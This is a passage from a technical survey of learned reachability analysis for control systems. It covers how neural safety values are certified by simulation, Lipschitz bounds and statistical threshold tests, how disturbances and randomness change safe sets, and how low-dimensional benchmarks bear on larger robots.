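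Trained networks never fit the equation exactly, so they can also be too cautious. The theorem shows that a better fit alone will not make a region safe.

### Simulating the policy instead of trusting the network

The corrections below offer different kinds of guarantee. If the model is accurate, simulation and certification give a deterministic guarantee that every state they accept is safe. Raising the threshold after random tests gives a statistical guarantee, which allows a small fraction of the accepted states to be unsafe.

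Hsu and colleagues treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". They discard the value it predicts for a state and simulate its policy from that state, counting the state as a success only if the run reaches the target without failing first. With an accurate simulator, this removes every false success (Section 5).

On the two steered cars from Section 6, the false-failure rate fell from 5.1% to 4.8% for the fast-turning car and stayed at 2.5% for the slow-turning one. The paper does not say which reference it used for the new rates. It was probably the analytic reach-avoid set, because the simulated labels match the policy's own runs by definition and would show no errors against them. If so, the remaining false failures are states where a better policy would succeed. Simulation cannot correct them because it only tests the learned policy.

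The method can also run as a filter. Before the car carries out a proposed control, the program simulates the learned policy from the state that control would lead to. If the simulation succeeds, the car may use the control. Otherwise, it follows the learned policy.

A finite simulation can settle a reach-avoid question because the run ends at the target. It can show that a system will stay safe forever only if it ends in a set already known to be safe, such as the base set in Section 4. Each simulation must also finish before the next control is due, and it certifies only its own starting state.

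### Certifying a neighbourhood

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, extend the check to every state within a small distance of the one simulated. They first learn a reach-avoid value in which margins t steps ahead are multiplied by γ^t. As with the sign-keeping equations in Section 3, this discounting leaves the exact region unchanged. It also bounds the value's slope (makes it Lipschitz) if γL < 1, where L is the most by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. Without discounting, the value can jump at the boundary, and a network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. For the double integrator with forward-Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, L is about 1.051, so this condition requires γ to be below 0.951.

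The program computes the certificate by simulating the learned policy from one state and recording the controls, without using the learned value. If a second run starts within a distance e of that state and receives the same controls, the two runs are at most L^t · e apart after t steps. The program subtracts the largest change in margin that this distance allows. If the simulated run still reaches the target without failing after this subtraction, so does every run that starts within e and receives the same controls. A bounded disturbance adds to the distance but does not change the method.

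A safe state can fail the test, and the test becomes stricter as the run gets longer. On the double integrator, the formula lets a distance of 0.1 grow to 0.21 after 15 steps and to 2.0 after 60, but the actual distance after 60 steps is at most 0.62. Many safe states with long runs will therefore fail. A second version of the certificate bounds the possible states more tightly and finds the worst one by *second-order cone programming*, a kind of optimization that solvers handle reliably. This version rejects fewer safe states but takes longer. Both versions still ran ten times a second in the paper's examples.

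Li, Lee and colleagues tested the method on a two-drone race with 12 state variables and a highway overtaking task with 10. The learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the starts in the learned region for the drones and 99.2% for the highway. It succeeded every time in both tasks from starts in the region certified by cone programming. Real drones also succeeded from 50 certified starts, after the researchers excluded a few crashes they attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking camera failures. The certificate doesn't cover either cause. The paper shows the volumes of the learned and certified regions only in a plot, so it is hard to say precisely how much smaller the certified region is.

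Another deterministic approach is to certify the network itself. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* aims to train value networks that a program can formally verify, and *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* seeks formal bounds on the error of learned reachable sets. If the learned value is provably wrong by at most E everywhere, raising the safety threshold above E removes every false-safe state.

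### Raising the threshold

Without such a bound, the designer can use simulation to estimate how far to raise the threshold. Lin and Bansal (2022) proposed this for DeepReach in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. The correction is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails, so every state with a higher value is safe under that policy. For the optimistic classifier in Section 5 with a full-braking policy, the correction is 0.91 and removes 22% of the safe set.

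Nobody can simulate every state, so in practice the correction comes from a random sample. One badly misjudged state can then determine the threshold for the entire region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. The designer fixes a threshold, simulates the policy from N random states above it and counts the failures k. If

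Σ C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^(N−i) ≤ c, summed over i from 0 to k,

then at most a fraction q of the region is unsafe, with confidence 1 − c. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe fraction were exactly q, so a small sum makes a fraction that large implausible.

If no run fails, the condition becomes (1 − q)^N ≤ c. To show that at most 0.1% of the region is unsafe, a designer needs about 4,600 runs without a failure for c = 0.01 and 36,800 for c = 10⁻¹⁶. Near-certainty therefore takes only about eight times as many runs. Such a small c also lets the designer try several thresholds. Testing a thousand of them, chosen in advance, at c = 10⁻¹⁶ leaves a chance of at most 10⁻¹³ that any of the resulting statements is wrong.

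The paper derives the test by *scenario optimization*, which imposes a condition on a random sample of states instead of on all of them and can discard a few violations. *Conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out examples to bound the errors on new ones, gives the same formula. Lin and Bansal prove that its usual "split" form reduces to the scenario method in general, so using both adds no evidence.

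In a problem with nine state variables, where three steered cars must avoid each other, the verified region filled 56% of the state space and was at least 99.999% safe when the test accepted no failures. When the test accepted some failures, the region grew to 81% of the state space and was at least 99.974% safe.

Lin and Bansal also retrain the network to predict the outcome of its own policy. They give errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the usual weight, so training concentrates on values that are too high. At a guaranteed safety of 99.99%, this increased the verified region for the three cars from 78.2% to 80%. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network had no verified region, while the retrained one had a region covering 19% of the state space. The original policy could evidently land the rocket from many states, but the network's values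 did not identify them.

Before the threshold test, Feng and colleagues apply a correction in the final training stage, which penalizes false-safe errors 100 times more heavily (Section 4). Leaving out that stage shrank the verified region by about an eighth on their model race car but made almost no difference on the vertical drone. With all training stages, the drone's verified region had about 94% of the volume of the grid solution.

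A statistical guarantee applies to the region only on average, so if the test allows 0.1% of states to be unsafe, those states may all lie in a doorway the robot uses every day. Drawing the test's start states from the robot's normal operation would address this, but the guarantee would then hold only while the robot continues to operate that way.

### Learning a lower bound

Jang and Xiao try to make the network err on the safe side during training. They replace the equation with two inequalities:

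W ≤ ℓ everywhere;

max over u of ∇W · f(x, u) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0.

From any state with W ≥ 0, the control that attains this maximum keeps W from decreasing over the remaining time. The margin is at least as large as W, so it also stays nonnegative, and the state is safe for that time.

A function that is negative everywhere could also satisfy both conditions, so training raises W on average while penalizing violations of the second inequality. The first inequality holds almost by construction, because the network subtracts a nonnegative amount from a smoothed margin. Jang and Xiao prove that for every state with a positive safety value, some function satisfying both conditions labels that state safe. The conditions therefore barely reduce coverage.

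Random samples can still miss the wrong solution in the barrier example, because it violates the second inequality only along the ridge, where they rarely fall. The training program therefore searches for counterexamples. In each round it scans 4,096 random combinations of obstacles and remaining time, moves from them towards larger violations, and stores the worst 64 for further training. On two million new combinations, the violation rate was 0.08% with the search, 0.22% without it, and 0.16% when the same number of random training points was added instead.

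The main test uses a steered car that must avoid round obstacles for one second. A single network handles any layout by taking up to six nearby obstacles as input. If there are more, the program merges some into larger discs, which is a conservative approximation. In the nine test settings that needed no merging, the network covered 96.7% to 99.9% of the true safe set, with no false-safe states beyond the grid solver's tolerance of 0.02 and no collisions in simulation. Each of the six other methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one setting.

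The clearest evidence for the theory comes from training the same network on the equality alone. In a smaller set of tests, that version missed 0.69% of the safe set, compared with 0.89% for the final version, but it had false-safe states and a collision rate of 0.14%. The final version had no false-safe states and no collisions. Jang and Xiao also cite DeepReach networks trained separately for each layout, which still collided in up to 0.7% of runs after 48 minutes of training. This evidence is weaker because those networks had no false-safe states by then, so their collisions must have come mainly from the policy rather than the labels.

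Jang and Xiao then used Lin and Bansal's test to raise each method's threshold, allowing 0.1% of the region to be unsafe. The table shows coverage before and after this correction for layouts with four discs and for dead ends formed by nearly touching discs. The PCR+ExactBC network takes the obstacles' positions and sizes as input, and the OCR network takes the robot's observation of its surroundings. *Template composition* solves the problem for each obstacle separately and takes the lowest value. This overestimates safety when the car can avoid either of two obstacles but not both.

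| Method | Four discs, before | Four discs, after | Dead ends, before | Dead ends, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 1.000 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| OCR | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| Template composition | 0.989 | 0.910 | 0.988 | 0.734 |
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.970 | 0.889 | 0.954 | 0.771 |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.967 | 0.966 |

The "before" and "after" figures come from different numbers of layouts, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. The larger drops show how much of the other methods' coverage depended on optimistic labels or unreliable policies. Even the grid solution loses some coverage, because its region extends up to the true boundary, where the simulated controller's time steps cause a few collisions.

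The method did less well in the three crowded settings that required merging discs, where it covered 86% to 94% of the safe set. In one layout it labelled 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All 784 points involved merged discs larger than any in training, and a check on the network's inputs flags such cases. Two of 48,000 runs with eight discs collided, both from states that the grid solution marks as safe.

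Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee, because training penalizes violations of the second inequality but cannot rule them out. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, the network's policy collided in 0.01% to 0.13% of runs from states labelled safe, depending on the setting. For starts within half a metre of an obstacle, the rate was 0.3% to 0.5%, compared with 1.1% to 2.0% for PCR+ExactBC.

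## What changes when the system is disturbed or random?

In the examples so far, the next state depended only on the current state and the control. Real systems also face disturbances such as gusts, slippery roads and other drivers. A state that is safe in still air may be unsafe in wind, so the definition of a reference set has to specify the disturbance too. The definition can require safety against the worst disturbance within a limit, or safety with a given probability when the disturbance is random.

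### The worst disturbance within a limit

Let the next state be f(x, u, d), where the disturbance d can take any value in a fixed set. The robust safety value assumes that d always does the most damage:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls the set of states where V(x) is zero or positive the maximal robust safe set. The disturbance can represent weather, but it can also represent errors in the model, such as friction that the equations leave out, as in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*.

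In this equation the controller picks u first, and the disturbance picks d knowing u. This order can change whether a state is labeled safe. Suppose a robot and an opponent each choose the left or right door and collide if they choose the same one. The opponent can always cause a collision if it sees the robot's choice first, but the robot can always avoid one if it sees the opponent's choice first. A solver and a learner that use different orders can therefore label the same state differently without either making an error.

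Giving the disturbance the advantage is the cautious choice, but the disturbance still must not depend on future control inputs. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require its strategy to be *non-anticipative*, meaning that if two control sequences agree up to some step, the disturbances must also agree up to that step. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of strategy and notes that every state is then either safe or unsafe, never both.

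For the double integrator in continuous time, it makes no difference whether the control or the disturbance moves first. The two add together, so the best control and the worst disturbance are the same in either order. *Path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations in infinite dimensions* (2017) proves that the two players' guaranteed results are equal under a general requirement of this kind, the *Isaacs condition*.

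If the control can accelerate by 0.5 and the disturbance by 0.1, the point can brake at only 0.4 in the worst case. Its stopping distance grows from v² to v²/(2 · 0.4) = 1.25v², and a point moving right is safe when p + 1.25v² ≤ 5. From (0, 2.1), it stops at 4.41 without a disturbance, but the worst disturbance carries it to 5.51, past the wall at 5. For a disturbance of up to D, the area of the safe set is 42.16 · √(1 − 2D).

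| Disturbance limit D | Braking left | Stopping distance | Area of robust safe set | Share of undisturbed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | v² | 42.2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.25v² | 37.7 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.67v² | 32.7 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5v² | 26.7 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5v² | 18.9 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0 | unlimited | 0 | 0% |

The first 0.1 of disturbance removes 11% of the set and the last 0.1 removes 45%, so the disturbance limit needs the most care when the disturbance is nearly as strong as the control. The limit also has to be the same in training and testing, because a learner that perfectly recovers the undisturbed set has a false-safe rate of 11% against the reference for D = 0.1.

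### Two learned games

Li and colleagues trained networks on a reach-avoid game with the update

V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max{ r(x), γ max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }.

As with the sign-keeping equations in Section 3, the exact solution gives the correct set for every discount factor γ below 1. Their first test was a double integrator with a control of ±1, a disturbance of ±0.5 and steps of 0.02 seconds. They called their reference tabular Q-learning, although it ran the update at every point of a grid, as a solver does. The network's regions looked similar to the grid's. But the grid's regions changed somewhat with γ. In theory they should not, so at least some of these "ground truth" sets were wrong.

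Li and colleagues suspect that powers of a small γ become hard to distinguish from zero. If a state needs 100 steps to reach the target, its value is at most 37% of the target's highest margin when γ = 0.99, and at most 0.003% when γ = 0.9. The value can also be close to zero just outside the set, so a small interpolation error can change a state's label. Solving the same problem with several discount factors is an easy way to check a reference of this kind, because any difference between the resulting sets is numerical error.

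Their larger test had six state variables and no reference to compare against. A cart had to reach a target zone while keeping its distance from two other carts. The network supplied both the control policy and the disturbance policy, and the cart succeeded from 85.4% of 1,000 starts in the learned region. Adding a training penalty that pushes all values down raised the success rate to 91.3% and shrank the region by 17.5%. When they adapted the method to learn a maximal safe set for the same carts, the cart stayed safe for 600 steps (12 seconds) from only 79.2% of the starts labelled safe. In that version the correct value is exactly zero throughout the safe set, so the threshold lies on the plateau described in Section 3.

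A better opponent might have lowered all of these rates. An incomplete search over disturbances makes a learned region too large, because the learner misses disturbances that would have caused failure. An incomplete search over controls makes the region too small, as Section 4 explained.

Hsu and colleagues trained the attacker and defender of Section 7 in 2021. Their game has six state variables, and the attacker must reach a disc in the middle of a round arena without leaving the arena or coming within 0.25 of the defender. They compared the network's prediction for each of 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) starting states with the outcome of a 100-step run in which the network steered both cars. The false-failure rate was 6.7%, and the false-success rate was 23.3%, about three times that of their single cars in Section 6. The opponent may not explain the increase, since their simulated lunar lander,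 with six state variables and no opponent, had a false-success rate of 20%.

These rates don't show whether the defender plays well. Hsu and colleagues tested that with the search described in Section 7, which tries all 3¹⁰ sequences of defender commands. The search beat the attacker in a third of the sampled starts where the learned defender had lost. It did worse than the learned defender in only 1.2% of the starts where that defender had won. It did worse in those cases because it holds each command for five steps, which rules out some manoeuvres.

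The attacker's policy is fixed, so a list of commands can achieve whatever a reacting defender could, except that a reacting defender could turn more often. The search therefore finds something close to the worst defender for this attacker. It doesn't give the reach-avoid set of the game, because a better attacker might have won from some of the starts where this one lost.

Training against an opponent remains difficult. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that the two policies can oscillate as each adapts to the other.

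### When the disturbance is random

A worst-case set can be needlessly small if the worst gust hardly ever comes. A designer who knows how likely each disturbance is can ask for the probability of success instead. Let P_k(x) be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the target within k steps without failing first. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the failure set. Everywhere else P₀ is 0, and

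P_k(x) = max over u of E[ P_{k−1}(f(x, u, d)) ],

where E is the average over the random disturbance. The reference set contains the states whose probability is at least a chosen threshold. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its largest p-reach-avoid set in this way, but without a time limit.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, use a test with a known answer. A point on a line can move at up to speed 1 in either direction while random noise disturbs it, and it must reach position 2 within two seconds. The best policy is always to move right, and a standard formula gives the probability of arriving in time. The point must start at −0.41 or beyond for a 50% chance, at 1.08 or beyond for 90%, and at 1.83 or beyond for 99%, so the reference set depends on the chosen probability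 threshold. The boundary is also harder to learn at high thresholds, because the same error in probability moves it further. A network that overestimates the probability by 0.01 misplaces the boundary by 0.06 at the 90% threshold and by 0.13 at the 99% threshold.

The requirement to stay safe has no natural end time, which causes a problem when the noise is unbounded. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, for example, a gust of any size is possible. Suppose the best control still leaves a one-in-a-million chance of failure at every step. At ten steps per second, the system has a 42% chance of surviving a day and less than a one-in-100-billion chance of surviving a month. The probability of surviving forever is zero from every state, so the infinite-horizon safe set is empty for any probability threshold above zero. The designer therefore has to choose a finite horizon as well as a threshold.

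*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under a given policy, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state if and only if there is a set of safe states that it never leaves, with probability one. Such a set can exist when the noise is bounded. For example, if the random acceleration of the double integrator never exceeds 0.1, the robust safe set in the table meets this condition under a policy that brakes fully at the set's edge. Even when such sets exist, checking an infinite horizon directly may be impractical. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) instead checks a finite horizon and relies on a backup policy and an invariant set after that.

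### Learning the probability

Ordinary reinforcement learning suits probabilities better than safety margins because it adds up rewards, while the safety value takes a minimum (Section 1). Hoshino and Nakahira remove this mismatch by adding the remaining time to the state and freezing the system once it enters the target or the failure set. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it is in the target when time runs out, and 0 otherwise. Its expected undiscounted total reward is then exactly the probability of success.

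Random samples also help more when the disturbance is random than in a game against the worst-case disturbance, because a single observed disturbance reveals little about the worst one. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) replaces the average over next states with the estimate at a single observed next state, and the differences between the two average out over many samples.

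In continuous time, noise adds a second-derivative term to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For the point on the line, the equation is

∂V/∂t + max over u of u · ∂V/∂x + ½ ∂²V/∂x² = 0.

The last term is the smoothing term from Section 2, but with a fixed size instead of shrinking to zero. It removes the kinks that caused problems for networks in Section 7, but training on the equation alone still failed in six of ten runs. The networks in the failed runs learned nearly trivial functions, although their residuals were no larger than those of the successful runs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm found a good policy in all ten runs but estimated the probabilities less accurately. Hoshino and Nakahira start with reinforcement learning and gradually introduce the equation, which succeeded in all ten runs with errors as small as those of the successful equation-only runs.

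They also trained a network to recover a drifting car without losing control, a problem with eight variables including the remaining time. They had no exact reference, so they compared the predicted probabilities with simulations of each trained policy. The mean squared error was 0.0657 for reinforcement learning alone and 0.0586 for the combined method. The improvement came mainly from states far from those the reinforcement learning policy usually visits. Even the lower figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 in the probability, which is far too large to locate a 90% boundary.

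Restricting the policies can make the reference set too small. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) maximizes the chance of reaching the target while capping the chance of failure. In one of its examples, every policy that ignores time falls short of the best time-dependent policy by almost 100 percentage points. In *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) deliberately restrict the policies by optimizing the path that a simpler controller follows. This lets them bound the success probability of a quadcopter with 12 state variables, but a different kind of controller might do better than their optimum.

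*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports that the two methods from Section 6, RCRL and RESPO, have high violation probabilities in a grid world with random moves, while its own method has a violation probability of zero.

### Probabilistic invariant sets

*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) adapts control-invariant sets to random systems. From every state in such a set S, some policy keeps the system inside S for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the system stays in S, the same guarantee applies to the next N steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying in S throughout is multiplied by 1 − ε every N steps. With ε = 0.01 and N steps lasting ten seconds, the guaranteed probability of staying in S for an hour is 0.99³⁶⁰, or less than 3%.

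To compute the largest such set, a program starts with the constraint set K. It finds each state's highest probability of staying in the current set for N steps, deletes the states whose probability is below 1 − ε, and repeats until nothing changes. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) does this when the dynamics are unknown. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a system whose next state depends randomly on the current state and control. In a *linear* MDP, the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and control, with unknown weights.

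The program estimates the required averages from recorded transitions and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. For a fixed candidate set, any error in the result is on the cautious side, at a chosen confidence level. This guarantee fails if the same data are used to select and certify the set, so the method collects fresh data for certification.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the set as a filter on MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the filter.

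| Algorithm | Fully safe runs without filter | With filter | Runs that reached the goal without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The filter clearly prevents violations in this task, but the experiment barely tests the probabilistic theory. The car's motion contains no noise, and a finite list of features cannot represent it exactly. The task has two state variables, three controls and known equations, so a grid solver could have computed the maximal safe set, but the paper doesn't compare the learned set with that set. It also doesn't report how much of the safe set the filter excluded, which might explain why SARSA reached the goal less often.

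### A reference for the wrong system

An accurate solver can still produce the wrong set if its equations are wrong. Suppose the double integrator can brake at only 0.45, but the solver assumes 0.5. About 5% of the states in the computed set are then unsafe, the same error as the optimistic classifier in Section 5. When this set is the reference, a network that correctly learns the true set from the real system loses 5% of coverage, while one that copies the solver's error gets a perfect score.

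In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai show a steered car hitting an obstacle because its safe set is based on the wrong speed. The set was computed for 1.8 m/s, but the car travels at 2.0 m/s, so it turns away too late.

The remedy starts with a range of plausible speeds, here 1.2 to 2.4 m/s. At every step, the program simulates a learned avoidance policy at each plausible speed and keeps the worst result. If there are finitely many plausible speeds and the true speed is one of them, this result never overestimates safety over the simulated horizon. If the range is continuous, the program can only test a sample of speeds, so the guarantee no longer holds. As the car drives, new data narrow the range. Without that narrowing, the car avoided the obstacle so early that it missed its goal.

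On a two-link robot arm with an uncertain mass at its tip, the method avoided the obstacle in 99.5% of difficult trials, compared with 85% for a safe set based on the wrong mass. On a three-link arm, the rates were only 39.5% and 27.5%. The main reason was probably a poor learned avoidance policy, which a better estimate of the mass can't fix.

Herbert and colleagues update a grid solution instead. Their program measures the difference between the drone's actual and predicted acceleration. It then fits a *Gaussian process* to these differences, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every state, and uses the 99.7% interval as the new disturbance limit. If a measurement falls outside the old limit, the drone retreats to a smaller part of its safe set while the solver updates the solution.

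In one simulation, a drone that moves only vertically started with a disturbance limit of 0.3 m/s² and then met an updraft averaging up to 3 m/s² from a fan on the floor. Updating the safe set took 0.71 seconds when the solver started from the old solution and 2.43 seconds from scratch. Since the updraft pushed the drone away from the floor, the new set let it descend again. For the quadcopter with ten state variables from Section 2, an update took 206.6 seconds on average, so it had to stay in its reduced set for more than three minutes.

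The 99.7% probability applies to each state separately. The probability that the limit holds at all states at once is lower, and the updated set is only as reliable as that limit.

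## What do low-dimensional checks say about larger systems?

Almost every exact comparison so far has used a system with two or three state variables. Researchers then apply the same methods to drones, robot arms and humanoids, which have too many state variables for a grid solver. They treat a good score on the small system as evidence that the labels on the large one are right, although they can't check those labels against a grid solution.

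### Errors that don't depend on dimension

The main reason to trust low-dimensional checks as evidence about larger systems is that some errors don't depend on the number of variables. A programmer who swaps a minimum for a maximum, or gets the sign of the margin wrong, makes the same mistake in two dimensions as in 13. The resulting wrong region is obvious on a plot of the double integrator, but in 13 dimensions it may be mistaken for a training problem.

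The same goes for some biases in the learning equations. Under the discounted equation (Section 3), how far off a crash must be to look safe depends on γ and on the margins before and after failure, but not on the number of state variables. Chen and colleagues trained a network with this equation on a simulated humanoid walking on flat ground, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The network labelled 49% of the unsafe states safe, and on average its warnings covered only the last 22% of the time before a violation. They attribute this to one-step updates (Section 7), but discounting also biases the labels toward "safe". A small system with the same settings and equally distant failures should show both problems.

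A method that fails on a small system can still do well on a larger one. In *Contract2Reach*, DeepReach's overlap was only 0.186 on the vertical drone (Section 5) but 0.929 on a quadrotor with 13 state variables. The larger problem may have been easier, because the quadrotor only had to avoid one upright cylinder for one second.

### What gets harder

Small pockets of error become nearly impossible to find by random sampling as the number of state variables grows. A pocket that spans a tenth of the box along every variable fills 1% of a two-dimensional box and one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one. A million uniform test states would hit the pocket about 10,000 times in two dimensions and almost certainly miss it in ten.

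Exploration is also harder. A double integrator can start anywhere in its box, but a humanoid with a good walking policy seldom falls, so Chen and colleagues began each simulated episode with a random disturbance that pushed the robot towards an unsafe state. Their data cover the failures those disturbances cause but may miss others.

A small benchmark also gives the learner the exact state, which a robot with cameras doesn't have. Even perfect accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't rule out errors caused by missing state information. The car in Section 1, 15 metres from an obstacle, is safe at 17 m/s but can't avoid a collision at 20 m/s. A single sharp photograph looks the same at both speeds, so any function of that photograph must mislabel one of the two cases. A network that compresses images into a learned state has the same problem if the compression discards speed.

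Finally, the method itself may change between small and large systems. Jang and Xiao adjust a training penalty until violations of their safety inequality fall to a target rate. They set the target at 0.1% for the steered car but lowered it to 0.01% for the quadrotor with ten state variables, because the quadrotor collided 2.5 to 15 times as often with the car's target. To handle high dimensions, *Contract2Reach* concentrates training states near the boundary and takes the lower of two value estimates. It used neither technique on the drone, so its best check against a grid solution didn't test them.

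Some methods can't be applied to larger systems because they need grid solutions. Jang and Xiao compared their method with six others on the car, but left five of them out of the quadrotor test for this reason. Four of the five methods in Derajić's dissertation also need grid solutions.

### A 40-variable system with a known solution

One substitute for a grid is a large system built so that its solution is known. In the publisher–subscriber system from Section 5, a publisher x₀ influences 39 subscribers x₁ to x₃₉:

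dx₀/dt = −0.5x₀,

dxᵢ/dt = −x₀ − 0.5xᵢ − 20x₀²xᵢ + 0.4uᵢ, with each control uᵢ between −0.5 and 0.5.

The task is to make x₀² plus the average of the xᵢ² smaller than 0.25² at some moment within one second. *Contract2Reach* solves it without a grid.

No control affects the publisher, so its path is known in advance: x₀(s) = x₀(0)e^(−0.5s). Once that path is fixed, each subscriber's equation is linear and contains only its own control. Let Φ(s, σ) be the fraction of a displacement at time σ that remains at time s:

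Φ(s, σ) = exp( −∫ from σ to s of (0.5 + 20x₀(ρ)²) dρ ).

With its control at zero, subscriber i would arrive at

mᵢ(s) = Φ(s, 0)xᵢ(0) − ∫ from 0 to s of Φ(s, σ)x₀(σ) dσ.

Its control can shift this by at most

d(s) = 0.2 ∫ from 0 to s of Φ(s, σ) dσ

in either direction, where 0.2 is the largest control, 0.5, times its weight of 0.4. The closest it can get to zero at time s is therefore max{ |mᵢ(s)| − d(s), 0 }. Each subscriber has its own control, so all 39 can get as close as possible at the same moment, and the smallest achievable total is

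q(s) = x₀(s)² + (1/39) Σ max{ |mᵢ(s)| − d(s), 0 }².

The system can reach the target if and only if q(s) falls below 0.0625 for some arrival time s between 0 and 1. Checking this requires searching over only s, even though the system has 40 state variables.

The case where the publisher starts at zero, and so stays there, can be solved by hand. If every subscriber starts at y, 60.7% of y remains after one second, and the controls can remove another 0.157. The system can therefore reach the target when 0.607|y| − 0.157 < 0.25, or |y| < 0.672.

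The formula gives the correct label for any state, but the researchers use it only to draw reference curves on two-dimensional slices. They rely on rollouts for their million random starts. Applying the formula to those starts would have given a false-safe rate against the true set in 40 dimensions.

The publisher–subscriber system is solvable because its subscribers never affect each other and enter q(s) only through an average of 39 terms of the same form. A quadrotor lacks this structure, since its tilt redirects the thrust, which changes the speed and then the position. Success on the publisher–subscriber system therefore shows that a method can handle 40 inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the method can handle 13 variables that all interact.

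### A small problem inside a large one

Sometimes a realistic system contains a smaller one whose safe set is known. Jang and Xiao's quadrotor flies among spherical obstacles, between a floor and a ceiling three metres above it. Far from any sphere, its safety depends only on its height z and vertical speed w, and it can accelerate up or down at up to 1 m/s². This is the double integrator again, with a horizon of one second. A quadrotor rising at up to 1 m/s can stop within that second, so it is safe when z + w²/2 ≤ 3. A faster one is still rising when the second ends, so it is safe when z + w − 0.5 ≤ 3.

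Jang and Xiao sampled a million states with no obstacles nearby and found none that the network wrongly labelled safe. The network evidently accounts for the floor and ceiling whatever the values of the other eight variables, but the test does not show whether it accounts for spheres.

The vertical formula can also reveal false-safe errors where the full solution is unknown. A quadrotor that is bound to hit the ceiling is still unsafe when spheres are added, so every state the formula marks unsafe is unsafe in any room, and a network that labels such a state safe is certainly wrong.

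### Simulations can prove a state safe, but not unsafe

A rollout of the learned policy tests only one sequence of controls, so a failed rollout doesn't prove that the starting state is unsafe (Section 6).

From each test state of the quadrotor, Jang and Xiao simulated 1,027 control sequences fixed in advance, 1,024 of them random. They counted the state as safe if at least one sequence avoided every obstacle for one second. The resulting set is an *inner bound*, meaning it contains only safe states but may miss some.

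An inner bound contains only states known to be safe, so any state inside it that the network labels unsafe is a false-unsafe error. In rooms with 10 to 14 spheres, the network labelled about 86% of the bound safe, so it was wrong about the other 14%. The bound can't prove a false-safe error, because a state outside it may still be safe under an action sequence that nobody tried.

Random control sequences are least helpful near the boundary, where few controls work. Suppose a state is safe only if the controls take the right one of two extreme values in each of ten intervals. Then 1,024 random sequences of extreme values have a 63% chance of including the right sequence. With 15 intervals, the same number of sequences has a 3% chance.

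Using the inner bound and rollouts together can show whether collisions come from bad labels or a bad policy. Jang and Xiao trained DeepReach for a single large room. Of the states it labelled safe, all but 0.7% were inside the bound, but its own policy collided when started from about 13%. Most of those collisions therefore began in states that were truly safe, and rollouts alone would have made the labels look much worse than they were.

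### Slices, and agreement between runs

Two-dimensional slices can reveal a missing piece of boundary that random states would almost never hit (Section 5). The reference for a slice has to come from the full system, because the variables that the slice holds fixed at the start still change once the system moves. A grid solver therefore can't produce the reference by freezing those variables and solving a two-variable problem.

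Without such a reference, researchers can still compare training runs with each other. On the 13-variable quadrotor, *Contract2Reach* shows six slices for each of five learning rates. Across the learning rates, the boundaries nearly coincide, and the safe area on each slice changes by less than one percentage point. The paper presents this as evidence of consistency rather than accuracy. Runs of the same method can all make the same error, as guided DeepReach's did on one slice of the 40-variable system (Section 5).

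### Testing invariance on samples

A tester can also check whether a learned region is control-invariant without knowing the correct set (Section 4). Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*. Their network takes the joint angles and the direction the joints are moving, and predicts the highest speed from which the arm can stop within 45 time steps without hitting anything or exceeding its limits. The training labels come from optimal control rather than reinforcement learning, but the test works for any learned region.

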